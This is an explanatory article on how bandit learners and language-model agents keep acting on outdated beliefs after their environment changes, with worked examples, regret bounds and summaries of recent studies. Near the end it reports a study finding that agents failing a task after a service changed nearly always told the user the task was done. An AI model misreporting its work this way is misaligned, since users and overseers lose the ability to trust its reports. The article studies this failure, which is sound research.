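# How learned decision policies fail when their environment changes, and how sequential tests detect the change

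## What does a bandit learner do, and what counts as a change in its environment?

A multi-armed bandit problem is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each of many rounds, a learner, usually a computer program, picks one of several options and receives a reward that depends on the option. It tries to maximize its total reward. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay out at different rates, which is why researchers call the options arms. Companies use bandit methods to choose advertisements, news items, prices and recommendations. Most of the classical theory assumes that each arm has a fixed reward rate. In practice the rates change, and a learner that has settled on one arm gathers little new evidence about the others.

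A website shows each visitor one of two offers, A or B. A click counts as a reward of 1 and no click as 0. Offer A draws a click from 60% of visitors and offer B from 50%, but neither figure is available to the site at the start. Slivkins (2019) uses a similar example in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, in which a news site chooses headlines.

The site sees only the response to the offer it showed. If a visitor ignores A, the site can't tell whether that visitor would have clicked on B. Researchers call this bandit feedback, and it forces a compromise between exploration (trying an arm to learn about it) and exploitation (picking the arm that looks best so far). Pure exploitation can keep showing the worse offer forever. Suppose the site shows each offer once and then always shows the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A's first visitor ignores it and B's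 first visitor clicks. A's average is then zero and B's will always be above zero, so the site never shows A again. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use a similar two-arm case and attribute the failure to the missing feedback, because the averages would correct themselves if every round revealed the rewards of both arms.

### Four standard learners

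Explore-then-commit is the simplest remedy. The learner tries every arm a set number of times, then plays the arm with the highest average reward from those trials in every remaining round.

Epsilon-greedy spreads its exploration across all rounds. In each round, with probability 1 − ε it picks the arm with the highest average reward so far, and with probability ε it picks a uniformly random arm. At ε = 0.1, the site would give a random offer to about one visitor in ten, however poorly that offer had performed.

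The upper confidence bound method (UCB) explores where the data are thin. It computes an index for each arm and picks the arm with the largest one. In the version that Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, set out, the index of arm $k$ is

$$I_k = \hat{x}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_k}},$$

where $\hat{x}_k$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n_k$ is the number of times the learner has picked it, and $T$ is the total number of rounds. Say $T$ is 10,000, and the site has shown A 900 times with an average of 0.60 and B 100 times with an average of 0.50. A's index is 0.60 + 0.14 = 0.74 and B's is 0.50 + 0.43 = 0.93, so the next visitor sees B.

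Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, explores through random draws. When rewards are either success or failure, it keeps a Beta distribution for each arm, a curve over the arm's possible success rates with two parameters, α and β. Both start at 1, which makes the curve flat. Each success adds one to α, and each failure adds one to β. In every round, the learner draws a random success rate from each arm's curve and picks the arm with the highest draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the first arm has 600 successes in 1,000 trials, the second has 400 in 1,000, and the third has 2 in 5. The learner picks the first arm with probability 0.82, the barely tried third arm with probability 0.18, and the second arm almost never.

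### Regret, and why the guarantees lapse

Researchers score these methods by regret, the reward a learner gives up against some benchmark. When payoffs stay fixed, the benchmark is the best single arm:

$$R(T) = \mu^{*}\,T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t),$$

with $\mu^{*}$ the best arm's mean reward and $\mu(a_t)$ the mean reward of the arm picked in round $t$. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy, well tuned, keep regret to about the order of $T^{2/3}$. UCB does better, at about $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ arms, which is close to the best that any method can guarantee. If the gap between the arms is fixed, UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

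Now let A's click rate fall from 60% to 30% at some round the site does not know, while B stays at 50% throughout. A round at which the distribution of the observations changes is a change-point. With a change-point in the run, the best single arm is a weak benchmark, and dynamic regret takes its place. It compares the learner with the arm that is best in each round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{a}\mu_{a,t}-\mu_{a_t,t}\Big).$$

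If the fall comes halfway through 2,000 visitors, a site that always shows the better offer can expect 600 + 500 = 1,100 clicks. Showing A throughout would bring an expected 900 clicks, a dynamic regret of 200, while showing B throughout would bring 1,000, a dynamic regret of 100. B's ordinary regret is still zero, because B is the best single arm over the whole run.

The proofs behind the stationary rates depend on fixed payoffs in two places. One is UCB's bonus, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality limits how far an average can stray from the true rate when all the observations share that rate. Suppose the site has shown A 1,000 times at 60% and then 100 times at 30%. The average is about 57% and the bonus (again with $T$ = 10,000) is 13 percentage points, so the confidence interval runs from 44% to 70%. The true rate is now 30%, outside the interval that was supposed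 to contain it almost always, because old observations outweigh new ones. Mendelson and Tadmor call this effect belief inertia.

A learner also gets a better regret bound in a fixed environment if it rarely tries the inferior arm. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that any policy whose regret is logarithmic in a fixed environment must suffer regret of at least the order of $T/\log T$ once abrupt changes can occur. A policy that tries the inferior arm only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds leaves stretches of roughly $T/\log T$ rounds without a trial, and if the arm improves during such a stretch, the policy cannot detect it. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lower bound on regret is about 72,000, compared with 1,000 for the $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound that Garivier and Moulines give for every policy in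 a changing environment.

Dynamic regret also has a flaw, because it can depend on how the environment is described even when the data are identical. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example with one arm that succeeds 80% of the time and another whose success rate jumps at random to either 0 or 1 every round. The second arm can be described as constantly changing or as a fair coin that never changes, and the data look the same either way. Under the first description, the dynamic benchmark averages 0.9 per round because it is given each jump in advance. No real learner can average more than 0.8, so even the best possible learner has a regret of 0.1 per round forever. Dynamic regret makes sense when payoffs stay the same long enough after a change for data to reveal it, as they do in the example of the two offers.

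### Kinds of change

A's fall is abrupt. An environment that stays constant between a limited number of abrupt changes, or change-points, is called piecewise-stationary. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) show in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* that with $N$ changes, no learner can guarantee a dynamic regret below the order of $\sqrt{KNT}$. A could also decline gradually, from 60% to 30% in equal steps over 3,000 rounds. It would fall below B after the first 1,000 rounds, but nothing in the data would show when this happened. For gradual change, or drift, theorists measure the total movement $V$ in the arms' mean rewards instead of counting change-points. Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio (2026), in *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times*, cite a lower bound of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for drift. If $V$ and the number of changes stay fixed,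 this bound grows faster in $T$ than the one for abrupt changes.

Old conditions can also return. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of decision models that adapt without retraining, treats recurring change as a separate pattern because stale data then become useful again. The survey also sorts changes by how visible they are to the learner. When a site's operators end a promotion, they know the date and need no test to find it. Hidden changes are harder to classify, and Amiri and colleagues note that for demand in supply chains it is often hard to tell, even in hindsight, whether a shift was temporary or permanent.

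Many learners observe a context before they choose, such as the visitor's location or purchase history, and look for the best arm in each context. *Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of contexts, such as a change in audience, while the rewards in any given context stay the same. *Self-Tuning Bandits over Unknown Covariate-Shifts* (2020) studies bandits under this condition. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the common names "virtual" drift for a change in the inputs alone and "real" drift for a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs.

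A change in who visits a site can easily be confused with a change in how visitors respond. Suppose A draws clicks from 80% of returning customers and 20% of new ones. When two visitors in three are returning customers, A's overall rate is 60%. When only one in six is, the rate is 30%. If the site doesn't record which visitors are returning, it sees the same fall as in the running example, although neither group has changed its behaviour. A site that does record this can keep its estimates and continue showing A to returning customers and B, which draws clicks from 50% of each group, to new ones.

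A learner can misjudge its arms when some causes are unrecorded. In a medical example from Barboza and colleagues, sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of very sick patients changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery may change even though the treatment works as well as before. If severity was not measured, observational data alone cannot show whether the treatment's effectiveness or the mix of patients changed.

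A change is easier to detect when it affects the arm the learner is currently choosing. If A's click rate falls while the site is showing A, every new visitor provides evidence of the change. But if A stays at 60% and B rises from 50% to 80%, the site keeps showing A and sees clicks arrive at the usual rate, so it has no sign that it is losing 20 clicks per hundred visitors. According to Huang and colleagues, a stationary learner does badly mainly because it has learned to avoid inferior arms, and one of them may since have become the best. Similarly, a shop that has settled on low stock levels can miss a rise in demand, because when it runs out it records what it sold but not how many customers it turned away.

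A learner's own decisions may change its environment. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that deployed systems should keep learning, describe the matching system at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Each match changed the supply of drivers because it moved a driver to a rider. The two-offer example has no such feedback, because A's rate falls at the same round whatever the site has been showing.

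### The null hypothesis, false alarms and delay

A statistical test for change starts from a null hypothesis, a statement of what "no change" means, and measures how badly the data fit it. For the site, the null hypothesis might be "A still draws clicks from 60% of visitors". A shift in the mix of customers makes that statement false but leaves "A draws clicks from 80% of returning customers" true, so tests of these two hypotheses could give different results on the same visitors and both be correct.

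Chance alone will sometimes trigger an alarm when nothing has changed, which is called a false alarm. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. A crude rule illustrates the trade-off between the two. Suppose the site counts clicks on A in blocks of 20 showings and raises an alarm whenever a block brings 8 or fewer. It expects 12 clicks per block before the fall and 6 after. While A is still at 60%, about 5.7% of blocks trigger the alarm, or roughly one false alarm every 350 showings. Once A has dropped to 30%, a block triggers it 89% of the time, and the average delay is about 23 showings if the fall comes between two blocks. Lowering the limit to 5 clicks makes false alarms about 35 times rarer, or roughly one every 12,400 showings. But the average delay grows to 48 showings, and the site loses about five clicks by showing the worse offer 25 more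 times.

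## Why does a learner keep acting on outdated beliefs after a change?

A learner can stay on the wrong arm after a change for two reasons, and either can occur without the other. The average reward for its favourite arm may fall too slowly because it still includes rewards from before the change. Or another arm may have improved, but the learner has tried it too rarely since then to detect the improvement.

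### Old observations outweigh new ones

Suppose the site has shown offer A to 1,000 visitors at a click rate of 60%, and the rate then drops to 30%. After $x$ further showings, A's expected average is

$$\frac{600+0.3x}{1{,}000+x},$$

which falls below B's 50% only when $x$ passes 500. A learner that always picks the higher average shows the worse offer to those 500 visitors and loses about 100 clicks. If A had 10,000 showings behind it, the switch would take 5,000 more showings and cost 1,000 clicks. The crude alarm in the previous section, which counts clicks in blocks of 20, reacts to the same fall after about 23 showings, however long A's history is. The new data reveal the change early, but the average dilutes them.

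With $n$ old observations of A, the number of new ones it takes to bring A level with B is

$$n\,\frac{\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_B}{\mu_B-\mu_{\text{new}}}.$$

The learner therefore takes longer to respond to a smaller fall. If A drops to 45% instead of 30%, the learner needs 2,000 showings to switch. The loss is still 100 clicks, because it equals the lead A built up over B before the change (1,000 × 0.10).

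### A neglected arm can improve unseen

Suppose again that A stays at 60% and B rises from 50% to 80%, but the site has shown B only 50 times. The site is now slow to switch to B because it rarely shows B, not because it has too much old data. Just 25 showings at the new rate would lift B's average to A's level, but an epsilon-greedy site with ε = 0.1 shows B to only one visitor in 20. Those 25 showings take about 500 visitors, and the site loses about 95 clicks in the meantime.

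The $T/\log T$ bound that Garivier and Moulines proved for policies with logarithmic regret is a special case of a more general trade-off. Over a wide range of trial counts for the neglected arm, any policy satisfies

$$R_{\text{changing}} \;\ge\; C\,\frac{T}{R_{\text{fixed}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{fixed}}$ is the policy's expected regret when nothing changes, $R_{\text{changing}}$ is its expected regret when a neglected arm becomes the best one for part of the run, and $C$ depends on the reward distributions. The proof divides the run into equal periods and improves the neglected arm during one period chosen at random. A policy that seldom tries that arm is likely to miss the improvement.

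One of their simulations shows both faults in turn. Three arms give a reward 50%, 30% and 40% of the time. At round 3,000 the third arm jumps to 90%, and at round 5,000 it drops back to 40%. UCB moved to the third arm very quickly after the jump, because it had tried that arm so rarely that the confidence bonus was still large. The bonus didn't help after the drop, and UCB took a very long time to return to the first arm. By then it had up to 2,000 rewards from the third arm's good period, and by the formula above, each of them takes four new observations at 40% to bring the average down to 50%.

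### Three environments built to mislead standard learners

For each of three standard learners, Mendelson and Tadmor built an environment with a single change-point in which regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Proofs of earlier lower bounds usually change an arm's rewards while the learner is neglecting that arm. Mendelson and Tadmor's constructions also include the history that leads the learner to neglect it. The rewards are deterministic, so the failures do not come from unlucky samples.

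Explore-then-commit is the policy most easily misled by a change, because it never checks its choice after committing. The learner first tries each of $K$ arms $m$ times. Suppose that during those $mK$ rounds arm $K$ gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, so the learner commits to arm $K$. In the next round, arm $K$ drops to 0 and arm 1 rises to 1, and they stay there. The learner earns rewards only from its $m$ trials of arm $K$, so its regret over $T$ rounds is $T-m$. With 10,000 rounds and 100 trials per arm, it collects 100 out of a possible 10,000. Since $m$ cannot exceed $T/K$, the worst-case regret is at least $(1-1/K)T$ however much the learner explores.

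Epsilon-greedy can keep favoring an outdated choice even though it never stops exploring, because its average for each arm includes rewards from before the change. In one example, arm 1 gives a reward of 1/2 throughout, arm 2 gives 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second, and any other arms give 0. If the learner tries arm 2 $z$ times in the first half and $y$ times in the second, arm 2's average is $y/(z+y)$, which stays below 1/2 until $y$ reaches $z$. So arm 2 needs as many trials after the change as it had before to catch up with arm 1. Until then, every round in which the learner exploits goes to arm 1 and yields a reward 1/2 lower than arm 2 would give.

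A higher exploration rate ε doesn't solve this, because it adds zeros before the change at the same rate as it adds new trials afterward. Since the two halves are equally long, the probability that the new trials fail to outnumber the old ones by the end of the run is at least one half, whatever ε is. Exploration also reduces reward directly, since some of it goes to arms known to be worse. With two arms, the lower bound on worst-case regret is roughly $T(1+\varepsilon)/8$, or about 1,375 for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds. For any number of arms and any exploration rate, the worst-case regret is at least $T/8$.

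UCB is harder to mislead, because it adds a bonus for arms with few trials. In Mendelson and Tadmor's construction every arm pays 0 at first. The indices then depend only on the trial counts, and UCB works through the arms in turn until each has had $c$ trials. At the change-point arm 1 starts to pay 1, and every other arm starts to pay a small amount $\Delta$. All the indices are tied at that moment, so with probability $1-1/K$ UCB picks one of the other arms and receives $\Delta$. Write $b$ for $\sqrt{2\ln T}$. After $x$ picks, that arm still has the highest index if

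$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{c}}-\frac{b}{\sqrt{c+x}} \;<\; \Delta\,\frac{x}{c+x}.$$

The left side is the bonus that the picked arm has lost since the change, and the right side is its new average. Every arm that UCB has not tried since the change, including arm 1, still has an average of 0 and an index of $b/\sqrt{c}$. If $\Delta$ is at least $b/\sqrt{c}$, the inequality holds for every $x$, so the rise in the picked arm's average always makes up for its shrinking bonus, and UCB stays on that inferior arm for the rest of the run.

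With two arms, 10,000 rounds, $c$ = 500 and $\Delta$ = 0.192, suppose both arms give zero reward for the first 1,000 rounds. After that, arm 1 gives 1 per round and arm 2 gives 0.192. UCB's indices for the two arms are tied at 0.192 when the rewards change, so it is equally likely to pick either. If it picks arm 2, that arm's index rises to about 0.232 over the next 500 rounds and is still about 0.226 at the end, while arm 1's stays at 0.192. UCB therefore keeps picking arm 2 and receives 0.192 per round for 9,000 rounds instead of 1. If it picks arm 1, it finds the better arm at once, so the expected regret is about 3,600. By Mendelson and Tadmor's theorem, the worst-case regret is above $0.3(1-1/K)T$ whenever $T > 32K\ln T$.

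The same bound holds for the common version of UCB that replaces $\ln T$ with the logarithm of the current round. In that version, the index of an untried arm keeps growing, but too slowly for the learner to switch to that arm before the run ends. Even UCB that uses only a window of recent data has a worst-case regret of order at least $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

### What the worst cases mean for ordinary use

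Each of these environments is designed for one learner and one run length. In the UCB construction, the time of the change and the size of $\Delta$ depend on $T$, and the lock begins from an exact tie. The theorems show that none of the three learners can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$ when even a single change is possible. They do not show how often real environments come close to the worst case.

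The linear regret is avoidable in this task. Mendelson and Tadmor point out that EXP3.S, a randomized method that always keeps some weight on every arm, has regret of at most the order of $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$ in every environment with at most one change. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, that bound is about 445, ignoring constants.

UCB also does much better in the running example than in the environment built against it. Again let $T$ be 10,000. By the time UCB has shown A 1,000 times at 60%, it has shown B about 330 times, because it keeps the two indices roughly level. After A falls to 30%, each showing of A lowers its index, so B's share of visitors grows. Ignoring chance variation, A gets about 100 of the first 220 visitors after the change but only about 980 of all 8,670 visitors after the change, which loses a little under 200 clicks. In the constructed environment, UCB has an even chance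 of choosing the worse arm in every remaining round.

The learner that follows the higher average also loses more the longer A was ahead before it fell. If A falls after 1,000 showings, the loss stops growing at about 100 clicks, even if the site runs for years. In the epsilon-greedy construction, regret is proportional to $T$ partly because the change always comes halfway through, so a longer run also means a longer misleading history. A deployed system that has relied on one favourite for a year therefore stands to lose more from a change than one that started last week.

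Large losses can also occur without an adversary. In a second simulation by Garivier and Moulines, one arm's success rate moved smoothly between 10% and 90% in repeated cycles while the other arm's stayed at 50%. UCB failed to identify which arm was currently better. The moving arm also averages 50% over whole cycles, so the two arms look alike over the full history.

### Learners that start from historical data

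Many learners start with historical data. For example, a company that launches a product in Singapore may have sales data from the United States (Cheung and Lyu, 2024, *Leveraging (Biased) Information*). Using such data to initialize a bandit is called a warm start. Researchers call the historical data offline and the new observations online.

A warm start saves exploration if the old rates still hold. If they don't, the learner has belief inertia from its first round. With 1,000 archived showings of A at 60% and a current rate of 30%, the pooled average needs the same 500 new showings to fall below 50%. In general, the expected error of a pooled average is

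$$\frac{N_{\text{off}}}{N_{\text{off}}+N_{\text{on}}}\,(\mu_{\text{off}}-\mu_{\text{on}}),$$

where $N_{\text{off}}$ and $N_{\text{on}}$ are the numbers of offline and online observations of the arm.

The designers of a warm-started learner know which observations are old, which they wouldn't know if the change were hidden. The learner can therefore keep two averages for each arm, one with the archive and one without, but deciding which to use is hard.

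Suppose the archive puts A at 60% and B at 50%. Those rates may still hold, or B may have risen to 65%. The archive is the same in both cases, and only new trials of B can distinguish them. But the archive was supposed to let the learner skip most of those trials. Cheung and Lyu proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If a policy's regret grows more slowly than UCB's when the archive is accurate, there is another environment with an identical archive in which the policy does worse than UCB, with regret of a higher order than $\sqrt{T}$. Even an infinitely large archive would not help, because it would still contain no current data. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, proved a similar impossibility result for learners that must name the best arm with a set level of confidence, as in a clinical trial.

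The learner therefore needs outside information, which most methods take as a known upper bound $V$ on the difference between an arm's offline and online means. Cheung and Lyu's method, MIN-UCB, computes two indices for each arm and uses the smaller. One is the ordinary UCB index from online data. The other is the average of the pooled offline and online data, plus a smaller bonus for chance error and an allowance for bias equal to $V$ times the offline share of the data. With high probability, both indices are upper bounds on the arm's true online mean, so the smaller one is too.

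Suppose B has 1,000 archived trials and 100 new ones, with both sets averaging 50%. With the bonus formula from the earlier UCB example, the online index is 0.50 + 0.43 = 0.93. If $V$ is 0.05, the pooled index is 0.50 + 0.13 + 0.045, or about 0.68, and the learner avoids many trials of B. If $V$ is 0.4, the pooled index is about 0.99, so MIN-UCB uses the lower online index and the archive has no effect.

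Cheung and Lyu also calculated how much an archive is worth. For an inferior arm whose mean is $g$ below the best, their regret bound counts the archived observations as

$$N_{\text{off}}\,\max\!\Big(1-\frac{\omega}{g},\,0\Big)^{2},\qquad \omega = V+\mu_{\text{off}}-\mu_{\text{on}},$$

online ones. If the archive is in fact accurate, $g$ is 0.10 and $V$ is 0.05, then 1,000 archived trials count as 250. If $V$ is 0.10 or more, they count for nothing. The mismatch bound must be tighter than the difference between the arms, which is a lot to ask when the arms are close. An archive that understates an inferior arm is worth more than an accurate one with the same $V$, because it leads the learner to drop that arm sooner.

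In simulations with four arms, MIN-UCB did better than plain UCB when $V$ was small and about as well when $V$ was large. Methods that always used the archive did not match plain UCB when $V$ was large.

#### Anchoring Thompson sampling to the online average

Taking the smaller index does not work for Thompson sampling, which ranks arms by random draws instead of upper limits. The smaller of two draws may undervalue the best arm, while the larger may overvalue an inferior one. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed Anchor-TS, which instead scores each arm by the median of three numbers: the average online reward, a draw from a curve fitted to the online data, and a draw from one fitted to the pooled data. The pooled draw is often the median when the archive is accurate, because it then tends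 to lie close to the online average. A badly wrong archive tends to make the pooled draw an outlier, which the median excludes.

Anchor-TS also shifts the pooled curve upwards by $V$ times the archive's share of the data. Without this shift, if the archive made the best arm look worse than it is, a few unlucky early rewards could keep the learner from trying that arm often enough to correct the mistake.

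Li and colleagues tested Anchor-TS with ten arms over 10,000 rounds, with 50 repetitions and 2,000 archived observations. The best arm had a mean of 0.8 and the others 0.5, but in the misleading archive the best arm had a mean of 0.5 and the others 0.6. Anchor-TS had lower regret than standard UCB, standard Thompson sampling and MIN-UCB in every test with a misleading archive, including tests that varied the archive's size, the amount of bias, $V$ and the number of arms.

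Some of that advantage doesn't depend on the archive, because the median also reduces exploration. Anchor-TS beat ordinary Thompson sampling even with no offline data. The archive's role is also limited in the method's regret bound, which weights archived observations of an inferior arm by the factor $1-3\omega/g$, with a floor of zero. In the misleading setting, $\omega$ is 0.2 and $g$ is 0.3, so these observations get zero weight. Only archived observations of the best arm reduce the bound, and they count in full.

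The tests also never set $V$ below the true mismatch. They show that an overcautious $V$ does little harm, but not what happens when $V$ is too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

Even an accurate archive can hurt a learner's performance. In a test with a gap of 0.1 between the best arm and the rest, MIN-UCB did worse than plain UCB when most of the archive concerned the best arm. The archive shrank the best arm's bonus, so the learner tried the other arms more often before it could rule them out. MIN-UCB's guarantee limits how fast regret grows, but it does not ensure lower total regret than UCB in every run.

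#### Bounding the mismatch by direction

A single bound is even cruder when arms share features. In a linear contextual bandit, the learner predicts each reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the price of an offer and the visitor's device. An archive may give the right weight for price but the wrong weight for device. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) leaves such mismatches to future work, but *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses them.

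A bound on the total error in the weights is provably too coarse to determine how much regret a learner must suffer. The proof uses three environments with the same archive and the same bound, so the learner cannot use either to tell which environment it is in. In one, a single fixed choice is best throughout, and a learner that makes it has no regret. The other two are mirror images, and the learner must find out whether a hidden error is positive or negative, so every policy suffers regret in at least one of them.

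Han and colleagues therefore replace the single number with a matrix $M$ and a radius $\rho$ such that

$$(\theta_{\text{on}}-\theta_{\text{off}})^{\top} M\,(\theta_{\text{on}}-\theta_{\text{off}})\le\rho^2,$$

where $\theta_{\text{on}}$ and $\theta_{\text{off}}$ are the online and offline weights. $M$ is large in directions where the archive is reliable and small where it may be wrong. Their method, Ellipsoidal-MINUCB, takes the smaller of an online index and a pooled index, as MIN-UCB does, but widens the pooled index mainly in the unreliable directions. If the archive is accurate and settles all but $r$ of $d$ directions, regret is of order $\sqrt{rT}$ instead of $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 features and four unsettled directions, that is a fivefold reduction.

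When nobody can supply $M$ and $\rho$, a second version of the method estimates them as it runs. It takes the difference between the online and offline estimates and adds the uncertainty of both. Cheung and Lyu's impossibility result still applies. The estimated bound can never be tighter than the uncertainty in the online data, so it cannot be used to confirm that the archive is reliable in directions the learner has hardly tried.

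Han and colleagues ran simulations with five arms, five features, 20,000 rounds and 2,000 archived observations. The gains were largest when the archive covered the directions in which it was accurate. Otherwise, the method performed about as well as online learning. The version that estimates its own bound was more conservative. The theorems do not strictly cover the main simulation, because its weight vectors are longer than 2 and the confidence formula used a limit of 1.

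All of these methods assume that the mismatch arises once, between the archive and the launch, and that rewards stay fixed afterwards. If A's click rate falls a month after launch, $V$ does not cover the fall. The online average, which the methods use to guard against a stale archive, then also contains stale data.

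## Do language-model agents hold on to outdated beliefs too?

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model call tools, such as a calendar or a command line, and act on what they return. When a language model chooses repeatedly, it reads its earlier choices and their results as text in its context window, the text it can draw on for each answer, instead of keeping a running average that could become outdated. In principle, if its last five attempts failed, the model could disregard the fifty before them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that models often fail to do this, for different reasons. An agent may never look at the part of its environment that changed, may receive evidence of the change without noticing it, or may notice the change and carry on with the old plan.

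### Rigid choices between two arms

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 a simple bandit task. Each model chose between two planets for 100 rounds by answering X or Y, with its record of finds and failures in the prompt. They ran every condition 200 times.

In the symmetric version, both planets paid off 25% of the time. At the most deterministic setting, the models still chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. They nearly always began with X. After a round without gold, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time. In the asymmetric version, with rates of 75% and 25%, this rigidity lost the models few rewards. They picked the better planet in 95% to 98% of rounds, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 74 rewards, compared with the 75 expected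 from always picking the better planet.

The rewards never changed in this study, so it measures how little the models checked, not how they responded to a change.

To explain the choices, the researchers fitted a simple learning model. After each reward $r$, the value $V$ of the chosen arm moves a fraction $A$ of the way towards it, and the other arm's value stays where it was:

$$V \leftarrow V + A\,(r - V), \qquad P(\text{choose Y}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau (V_Y - V_X)}}.$$

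The fitted learning rate $A$ was between 0.09 and 0.22 in the symmetric task and between 0.17 and 0.33 in the asymmetric one. A larger $\tau$ makes the choice more deterministic, and in almost every condition $\tau$ was 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They attribute the rigidity to slow learning combined with nearly deterministic choice.

Slow learning is the weaker half of that explanation. At a rate of 0.2, a reward loses half its weight after about three more picks of the same arm, which is fast compared with a plain average over 100 rounds. Such a learner gets stuck because both values start at zero, so the first arm to give a reward moves ahead while the untried arm stays at zero. This still doesn't fully explain the data. If rewards enter the formula as 0 and 1, a learner with $\tau$ = 5 that values one arm at 0.25 and the other at zero picks the first only 78% of the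 time, but DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 picked the same arm again after 97% of failures. Some of the repetition may be habit, which the fitted model leaves out.

Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word, made Gemini-2.5 switch more often but lowered its average reward. At the highest temperature in the asymmetric task, it switched after 51% of failures but also after 32% of successes. Its share of picks for the better planet fell from 98% to 65%, and its average reward from 74 to 50. About 2% of its answers were neither X nor Y. Unlike UCB's bonus, temperature adds switches regardless of what the learner already knows about each arm. GPT-4.1 stayed rigid despite the higher temperature.

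### Bandits whose arms change

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used four arms whose mean payoffs started at 20, 40, 60 and 80, then drifted at random for 300 rounds with a steady pull towards 50. On average, the mean payoff of an arm that starts at 80 falls to about 63 by round 50. They compared 31 people with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and with three models that can reason in writing before they answer: o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

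People had the lowest regret. They picked the arm with the best record at a fairly steady rate, while the models' rate climbed to a peak around round 50 and then fluctuated. UCB also peaked early, which suggests that both UCB and the models settle on an arm as if payoffs were fixed and adjust late. Written reasoning cut the models' regret substantially and brought Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 close to the human level. Unlike people, though, they still did not seek out the arms with the most uncertain payoffs. Changing the temperature of the basic models had no systematic effect here either.

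Language models vary widely in how well they adapt when the best option suddenly changes. In *S1CogBench* (2026), a test of small models for quick decisions, a model called Jev chose the new best arm in 36.7% of the first five trials after a reversal and in 85.0% of trials 15 to 19. Another model, Intern, went from 42.0% to 91.3%. Four others were still between 42% and 55% in the later trials. Minitaur picked the same arm in all 800 trials. The probability it gave that arm moved between 56% and 93% in response to the environment, but never enough to change its choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a similar result for Centaur, a model trained on human choices. Two arms paid off 80% and 20% of the time and swapped rates after 50 trials. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the arm that had been better, and in some runs it never switched, even though its training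 data included a reversal task.

### Not looking

A bandit learner sees the reward of the arm it picks, but software may accept an agent's outdated request and return no sign of trouble. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest. An agent completed a task on one version, then a similar task on either the same version or, without warning, the other. Other agents did only the second task. Agents could find the documentation with one search, but in some tests it gave only a number's permitted range, not its meaning.

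In those tests, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, mostly when their default guess was right. Agents with valid experience always succeeded, and agents with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. These figures combine results from six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash.

Experience made the agents much less likely to check the documentation. When the documentation was complete and the meaning of a number had changed, newcomers searched the documentation in 70% of runs. Experienced agents searched it in at most 6%, whether or not their experience was valid. The success rate after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

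Telling agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read the documentation raised it to 99% when the instruction was next to the request. The same instruction lowered success to 29% when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a session), because agents followed it in the first task and ignored it in the second. Reading the documentation also did not help when it lacked the answer. The most dependable remedy was telling agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch. This raised success to 91% when the documentation was complete and 69% when it was incomplete, but required more than twice as many model calls.

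When Xu and colleagues wrote the agents' "experience" of the earlier task themselves and included a read-back step, the agents copied that step, so their success rate after the change was 88%. Studies that use invented histories may therefore understate the problem.

### Not noticing

Showing an agent the evidence helps, but not always. When Xu and colleagues made every request return the stored record, the success rate rose from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent did not correct an error that was visible in the record.

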